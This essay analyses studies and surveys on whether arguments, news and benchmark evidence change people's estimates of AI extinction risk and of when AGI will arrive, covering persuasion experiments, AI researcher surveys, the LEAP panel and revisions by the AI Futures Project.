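| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic | Top three |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and widen access to them | Top three |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | Top three |
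| Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate animals | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Middle |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | Middle |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | Low |
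| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, which generally bring large risks | Low |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can leave everyone worse off | Low |
| Control | AI may contribute substantially to music | Low (third from bottom) |
| Expert opinion | Experts give extinction from AI a substantial probability | Lowest |

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. With an average estimate of about 24%, that is roughly the change that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.07 should produce. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In a sample of 500, about 100 people went up and 75 went down, and a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if each person who moved were equally likely to go up or down.

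The ranking is even less certain, because each text had only about 45 readers. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. One such change would lower the average of a 45-person group by 0.6 percentage points, almost half of the overall effect.

The music text ranked third for compellingness. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell real arguments from noise. One reader of the post pointed out that the text may well have been compelling, but as an argument about music. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to whether anyone changed their mind about extinction.

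Campaigners often cite worried experts, but the text on expert opinion gave 5% as an example of the experts' probability, and the median participant had started at 11%. Readers who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimates, so people may have understood this "worst" argument perfectly well.

### Counterarguments and answer formats

In some of the smaller rounds, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. One counterargument to the second species argument was that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their risk estimate, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling.

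The group had only forty people, but chance alone would rarely produce a split as lopsided as 21 to 7. One commenter found it embarrassing, as a human, that a few counterarguments could reverse the effect, and suggested following each with a reply. But the reversal could be reasonable. The counterarguments came last and went unanswered, and someone who had assumed there was a strong case for extinction might become less worried on seeing its advocates list such obvious objections to it. Still, an experimenter can influence the direction of the result by choosing what text follows the arguments.

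People's estimates also depended on how they entered them. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Young attributed this to the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" making low answers look more acceptable.

Slider users changed their answers most often, in both directions. Grace thought this was because it is hard to hit the same point twice if you don't remember it. If so, much of the movement came from imprecise use of the slider. People using buttons moved about as often as people typing numbers, which surprised Grace because a change has to be fairly large to reach the next range. To calculate the average, Grace treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, so someone who went from the 1–5% button to the 5–25% button counted as moving from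 2.2% to 11.2%, a nine-point jump, even if their real change was from 4% to 6%. An average effect of 1.3 points is small compared with errors like these.

### People who expect AI to stall

Another reader asked whether it mattered if participants thought AI progress would stall. People who believe that nobody will build AI much better than today's language models in the next 40 years have little reason to fear extinction in that time, however good the argument about what powerful AI would do.

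Taken literally, the question avoids this problem because it begins "If humanity develops very advanced AI technology". A person who thinks such AI is nearly impossible can still give a 40% chance that it would end in disaster. But several of the arguments start from a premise that such a person doubts. The argument about inferiority opens with the claim that AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions, and someone who rejects that claim may not take the later steps seriously.

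Some participants probably also missed the "if" in the question. The one who went from 26% to zero commented on AI's effects in the "near future", which the question hadn't mentioned. Suppose a reader gives very advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving this century, and an argument persuades them that, if it arrives, the risk of catastrophe is 40% rather than 20%. Their answer rises by 20 points if they answer the question as written, but only from 2% to 4% if they give their overall probability of catastrophe. The argument would then seem to have had little effect, even though it doubled their estimate.

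Grace and Young could have checked this by first asking people how likely they thought very advanced AI was by some date, then comparing those who expected it with those who didn't. Neither their poll nor the Harvard poll set a deadline, so neither could detect a change in when people expected such AI.

### Essays, headlines and videos

In an older experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander did ask about arrival. He asked more than 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Only about half the readers answered questions beforehand, so that Alexander could see whether doing so affected their answers afterward. It made little difference.

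| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The belief about arrival moved by 0.2 points, half as much as the belief about hostility, and overall concern rose by 0.5 points. All three changes were statistically significant, but Alexander reported a comparison with the placebo group only for overall concern, which the AI essays affected more than the placebo did. Some of the 0.2-point change could therefore have come from demand effects. The question also asked about arrival by 2100, so it would have missed most of a shift from, say, 2070 to 2040.

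About two-thirds of the rise in concern was still there a month later, although 1,280 of the 3,627 participants didn't come back. A commenter wondered whether the result would replicate with a less beloved experimenter, a fair worry since the participants were fans. They were also unusually well informed, as 60% said they knew the debate at least fairly well. The 38% with only "a little familiarity" became 0.8 points more concerned. The gap is in the same direction as at Harvard, but Alexander didn't think it was large enough to mean much.

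*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with a broader sample of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about catastrophic risks from AI. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

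The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

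The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, particular harms, which is different from asking about AI progress. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that the question may mix up likelihood and impact. They also asked how likely various outcomes were within the next ten years. Answers to that question depend partly on beliefs about timing, but those beliefs can't be measured separately.

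Some smaller studies have reported much larger effects. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, in which the average estimate of the chance of human extinction due to AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after people saw a media item. *AI x risk in the news* reports that average concern rose after every item tested, by 0.7 points for a Fox News video and by 1.5 for items from CNN and *The Economist*. Real journalism may persuade people better than a bare list of premises, but it also makes it easier for participants to guess which answer the researcher wants.

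The question asked probably affects the results as much as the material does. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which 79% of 100 people said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risk after about three minutes. In Grace and Young's main round, 20% raised their estimates. Wilson asked participants only once, after the reading, whether their level of concern had changed, and offered three degrees of "more concerned", "no change" and a single "less concerned". The death-penalty experiments found that people can report a change that doesn't appear when researchers compare their answers from before and after.

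Wilson had no control group that read something unrelated, and 20 of the 100 participants were friends and family. The text on expert opinion ranked second of four, whereas it had ranked last in Grace and Young's study. However, the differences between Wilson's four texts could easily be due to chance. Wilson wants to build a mass movement for AI safety and argues for it partly on the grounds that AGI may be only a few years away, but didn't ask participants when they expected AGI.

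### Three forecasts of transformative AI

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, came closest to testing whether hearing an arrival date changes people's own estimates. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three passages about job losses from transformative AI, each with a different arrival date (2026, 2030 or 2060). They ran the survey in March 2024, when the earliest date was less than three years away.

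According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced, experts in each passage predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The control group received no timeline. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, said how confident they were, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

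People who had read about the rapid development of AI predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but reading a shorter timeline didn't meaningfully change when people thought job losses would happen. Both findings could hold if a reminder of how fast AI is improving makes people predict slightly earlier dates, whichever year the passage gives. Comparing the readers of any passage with the control group measures the combined effect of the reminder and the year, so isolating the effect of the year requires comparing readers of different passages.

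The abstract and the university's article give no effect in years and no confidence intervals, but the precision can be roughly estimated from the sample size. With four equal groups of 610, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends about 0.11 standard deviations each way, or a little over two years if people's dates had a standard deviation of 20 years. The null result is therefore far more informative than Field's, which came from groups of about 22.

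If readers on average closed a tenth of the gap between their own date and the one in the passage, the group told 2026 and the group told 2060 would end up 3.4 years apart, since the two forecasts differ by 34 years. The experiment would have had a better than 80% chance of detecting that difference. A tenth is a modest assumption. The weighting formula for bell-shaped beliefs predicts a shift of that size for a reader who is uncertain about their own date by 15 years and thinks expert forecasts are typically off by 45. The experiment could have missed the change if the standard deviation of the answers was much larger than 20 years, which is possible if some people answered "never" or "in 200 years".

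Taken together, the three passages made people more worried about unemployment caused by technology, but only the 2060 passage had a significant effect by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible, but chance explains the result just as well. If all three passages had the same true effect of 0.12 standard deviations, each would have had only slightly better than even odds of reaching significance, so it would not be surprising if only one did.

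None of the passages changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for job retraining. Zhang's earlier paper *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) summarises three experiments in which raising awareness of automation also didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. The information did correct people's views of the threat to American jobs, so people can change a belief about automation without changing which policies they support.

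Averages may also hide changes in policy views. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labour market. It reduced their concern, but it pushed their policy demands in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, randomly assigned some of 1,041 British adults to use generative AI. Using it didn't make them feel that their work was more at risk, and they became more positive about AI.

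### Why the stated year had little effect

Menon and Zhang tested whether the threat of automation would seem more urgent if it were nearer, drawing on construal level theory, a psychological theory about how distance in time affects judgements of risk. It mostly didn't, and they call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". They acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, and that their survey can't track changes in any one person's views.

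"Stubborn" implies that people should have changed their beliefs more, but distrust of hype would be a good reason not to. The forecast of 2026 was extreme even among AI researchers. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A reader who knew this would have been right to give the 2026 passage little weight. The 2060 passage was much closer to the researchers' median, so distrust of hype can't explain why people also ignored that one.

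Inattention could explain both. People who answer online surveys often skim, and the year is easy to miss in a passage about teachers and nurses losing their jobs. If half the readers didn't notice it, the gap between the groups would be half as large. The overall rise in concern suggests that at least some people took in the general message. Asking which year the passage gave would identify those who remembered it, and a conversation would be harder to skim. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, compared a dialogue with an AI model to a single message and to a chat about an irrelevant topic, such as cats versus dogs. A similar comparison would also work for a forecast of AGI.

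People may also have already had a date in mind. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that the US public's median forecast was that AGI was only two years away. Anyone who already expected this in March 2024 would have learned little from the 2026 passage. Expectations vary between countries, though. The Swedes surveyed for *When Will AI Transform Society?* put AGI more than 20 years away. An American who expects AGI in two years may also be imagining something much weaker than a system that could replace a nurse.

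Existing expectations can't be the whole explanation. Any date a person starts with is at least 17 years from 2026 or from 2060, so at least one of the passages should have been news to them. The year could still have had little effect if people trusted only forecasts close to their own. Someone who expected automation in 2055, for example, might dismiss 2026 as hype. Some of this distrust is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a surprising claim is a reason to doubt its source.

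Some readers may have believed the forecast without changing their answer. The passages were about when AI could replace workers, but Menon and Zhang asked when jobs would be automated. A nurse might accept that capable AI will exist in 2030 and still expect hospitals, regulators and patients to take another 20 years to adopt it. To detect that change in belief, Menon and Zhang would have had to ask separately when people expected the AI to exist, preferably both before and after they read the passage.

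## Forecasts that moved as AI advanced

Menon and Zhang's readers barely changed their dates after seeing an expert forecast. Over a longer period, AGI forecasts have moved a lot in surveys of AI researchers, on forecasting websites and in the published estimates of several specialists. There is some support for the idea that evidence about AI's abilities changes people's timelines and discussion doesn't, but few of these sources followed the same people over time. When one group of researchers gave a date in 2016 and again in 2019, their combined forecast moved later.

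### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and various colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked separately about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and a later paper by Grace and colleagues reports the third.

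| Survey | Participants | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for machine intelligence moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys.

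The 2023 dates in the two columns are 69 years apart, a gap far larger than the change in either column. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. Only the machine-intelligence question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people of the difficulties. Some may also have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked not to. Whatever the cause, many researchers probably don't have a single date in mind and work one out when asked.

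Both dates still came about a third closer in a year (13 of 38 years, and 48 of 142). But forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller, moved only one year earlier on average across the 32 questions that the last two surveys shared. Researchers expected AI to do most of these tasks within ten years, so one year is perhaps an eighth of the wait. The same proportional change would have brought high-level machine intelligence about five years closer, rather than 13. Researchers' views on general AI seem to have changed more than their views on particular abilities would explain. They may have put less weight on obstacles that no single task captures, or the public discussion that followed ChatGPT may have influenced them.

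These surveys are now out of date. In July 2025, Grace replied to a forum question (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, still treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The 2023 respondents answered before any of the models that drove the revisions of 2025 and 2026 existed.

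### A changing average and a changing mind

The three surveys mostly reached different people, so their averages could have moved without anyone changing their mind, just as dropout could have moved the experts' median in the 2022 tournament. But a change in who answered probably doesn't explain most of the shift in 2023. That survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had little effect on opinion. The largest regional difference they mention is that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machine intelligence 11 years sooner. Even replacing everyone educated elsewhere with someone educated in Asia would not have moved the date by 13 years. Respondents had also published at a major venue the year before, so few can have entered the field because of ChatGPT. It is harder to rule out an effect from who chose to answer, since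 people excited by the new models may have been keener to take part.

Surveying the same people again would settle this. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 participants in the 2016 survey for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave answers that could be matched with their earlier ones. The question about high-level machine intelligence was worded the same way in both surveys. The group's date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076.

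Part of that delay comes from the passage of time, since a person who said "46 years from now" in both 2016 and 2019 pushed the date back by three years, perhaps without noticing. But the group's answer rose from 46 years to 57, so repeating an old answer can't explain the whole delay. Chance might, because the overall change wasn't statistically significant and the two question formats gave different results. The change had a p-value of 0.03 among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, but 0.86 among those who gave years for fixed probabilities, which is no sign of a change. With 49 people split between the two formats, the result is compatible with no movement or with a fairly large delay.

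Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 296 researchers who hadn't taken part in 2016. This new group's date for a 50% chance was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 group. One might have expected an earlier date from the new group, because its target was easier to meet. Machines had to beat the typical worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks.

Researchers' forecasts for particular achievements did move. In 2016 they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they gave it the same chance by 2034. The date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition came 29 years closer. These changes are especially notable because the 2019 survey asked when someone would publicly achieve each result, which can't happen before it becomes feasible. But researchers who expected the achievements sooner didn't tend to expect human-level machine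 intelligence sooner. So evidence of progress can change what people expect AI to do next without changing when they expect AGI.

The 2019 survey came before GPT-3, so it can't show how the same 49 people would have reacted to the models of 2023 or 2026. Zhang and colleagues called for larger groups and longer follow-up.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the members of LEAP, its monthly panel, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Members divided their probability across a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

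| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the shift in their averages. Superforecasters started lower than experts and moved about twice as far. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. A level on this scale is large, roughly the difference between credit cards and electricity, so some of the 74% still changed their forecasts noticeably.

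AI advanced during these nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025 benchmark results had already outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. After that, their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 changed only slightly, which looks cautious, but that forecast depends only partly on when they expect AGI. Someone whose AGI date moved from 2070 to 2055 might have had no reason to change their answer. The institute headed its report "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", although the impact question was the first it had repeated. For AGI, there is a forecast made in 2026 but no earlier one to compare it with.

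The LEAP question about three scenarios, whose answers the institute first misreported as probabilities, would be hard to interpret even if the institute repeated it. The 23% reported as the average expert's chance of rapid progress by 2030 was really a forecast of the percentage of panelists who would choose that scenario as the best match. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress only 10% likely. If it happens, they expect 80% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, they expect 15% to say so anyway. Their answer should be:

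0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

That is more than twice their real estimate of the chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because it can count panelists' votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a fair reason to ask it, but also a reason to ask the simple question of how likely rapid progress is, particularly as at least one panelist admitted to answering that one by mistake. If the figure rises in a later survey, panelists may expect faster progress, or they may only expect their colleagues to be more impressed by it.

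Forecasting websites have recorded much bigger shifts. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). People can join or leave the site at any time, so we can't tell how much of the 22-year change came from forecasters revising their own dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, though none seemed especially reliable.

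### Forecasters who gave their reasons

Survey researchers rarely ask people why their AGI forecasts have changed. FutureSearch, which charts individual forecasts over time, notes that most well-known people in AI either don't make specific predictions or don't update them. The exceptions are mostly people who forecast AI for a living or write about it constantly, so their forecasting habits may not be typical.

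Many of these forecasts rely on benchmark results, especially METR's "time horizon". This is the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, up from five for the version before it. The measurement was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra was revising a forecast of AI capabilities in 2026, not a date for AGI.

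Benchmark results can also count against short timelines. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, which might have raised the time horizon to eight hours by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, now plans to publish revisions to its forecasts every quarter. Two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to FutureSearch. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the second change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their milestone was the "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.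 Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Most of their reasons concern METR's time horizon, which Kokotajlo thought was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. But he also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. Cutting the target to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at Kokotajlo's rate. So perhaps a third of the revision came from a general impression of one new model, and the rest from measurements.

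In August the same group moved its forecasts only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group had begun to use other evidence, including how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a programmer.

The speed of AI research then became the main reason for revising forecasts. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) call METR's report the biggest single source of their next revision. Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timeline, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now every author thought one would probably arrive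 in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

One of their methods is close to a textbook use of Bayes' rule. They took their existing computer model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. However, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance. An outcome this unlikely under the model suggests that the model may be wrong in other ways too, which is a reason to trust the remaining simulations less. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

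People less often cite others' arguments as a reason for changing their forecasts. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) reported that recent events were already shortening Häggström's timelines when a podcast interview with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano added "further fuel". In that interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the US government could exist within a year if nothing slowed development. Häggström gave Christiano's words considerable weight because of Christiano's qualifications and experience. By Häggström's own account, this discussion of AI risk did shorten Häggström's timelines, and it contained a forecast as well as reasons to be afraid.

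### Too late, too fast or on the wrong evidence

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revisions but described many of them as "people fixing their failure to update previously". AI companies had been describing their faster progress for months. Carlsmith's argument about predictable changes implies that any forecaster who could guess what METR would find should have revised their forecast before the report came out. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now revising too far, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

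Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people changed their forecasts too quickly. The METR report is evidence that AI is automating AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that this could happen, but think progress will then stall for lack of data from other kinds of work. They should expect the same report whether superintelligence is near or far, so it gives them little reason to change their date. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with that position after more thought and new evidence.

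*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the measurements by comparing extrapolations of METR's time horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real research is that much harder for AI than benchmark tasks, rising benchmark results are weaker evidence about AGI than they appear to be.

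How well people predict benchmark results doesn't show whose timelines are best either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that both groups predicted the year's results about equally well.

Forecasters did have good reason to expect faster progress in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, as superforecasters had in the 2022 tournament. AI experts and Todd had also underestimated it.

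People may disagree less than they used to about the next few years while remaining far apart on when full automation will arrive. Ege Erdil, who had long argued that AGI was decades away, spoke with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Patel had expected more of a debate. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

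### Does evidence move timelines more than debate?

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts are some of the best evidence that timelines move in response to AI progress. Their dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. News about AI progress can explain both changes, but the standard arguments can't easily do so, because both forecasters had known them for years. A change of mood in the field could explain a survey in which everyone's dates move earlier, but a reversal by the same two people is harder to explain that way.

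Comparing these shifts with those from debates is somewhat unfair because the forecasts had much longer to move. Researchers' forecasts moved by 13 years in about a year, and the Metaculus median moved by 22 years in about three and a half. At those rates, a forecast would shift by one or two years in eight weeks without any debate. If dates had a standard deviation of 20 years and a correlation of 0.8 between the two answers, a before-and-after study of 22 people would reliably detect only a shift of about seven and a half years or more. Eight weeks of debate could therefore shift forecasts as much as eight weeks of AI progress does, and the studies would have missed it even if they had all asked for dates, which most didn't.

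Discussion of AI risk and advances in AI also tend to happen at the same time. Grace and colleagues write that the year before their 2023 survey brought major new models, two widely signed letters about AI safety and the first serious attempts at regulation. A researcher whose forecast changed that year could have been responding to GPT-4, to alarmed colleagues or to both. METR's report was similarly both a measurement and a message from a trusted source. If Mowshowitz is right that the companies had already said much the same, some people changed their minds in November because they trusted METR.

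People's own explanations only partly separate the influence of AI progress from that of discussion. In the eight-week debate, several worried experts attributed their lower risk estimates to events after GPT-4's release, and they may have been right. But people don't always know what changed their minds, and citing a benchmark score is more respectable than citing a persuasive friend. The AI Futures Project's explanations are easier to trust where they refer to numbers in a published model, since anyone can change one number and see how the date changes. Nobody can check in the same way how much being impressed by Opus 4.6 affected the forecast.

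These examples may also suffer from selection bias, because forecasters whose dates haven't moved usually don't write about it. LEAP surveys all its panelists, whether or not their views have changed, and most of them stayed within one level of their old answer in the period when Kokotajlo's forecast moved by more than a year. Evidence of progress may also have only a modest effect on people who don't revise forecasts for a living.

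A sudden announcement offers a cleaner test because opinions have little time to drift for other reasons. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that happened to be open when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, so forecasts from before and after the news can be compared. However, different people answered before and after, and the later respondents would also have read other people's reactions to the announcement. A study could address both problems by asking the same people twice and showing a random half of them the new results without the commentary.
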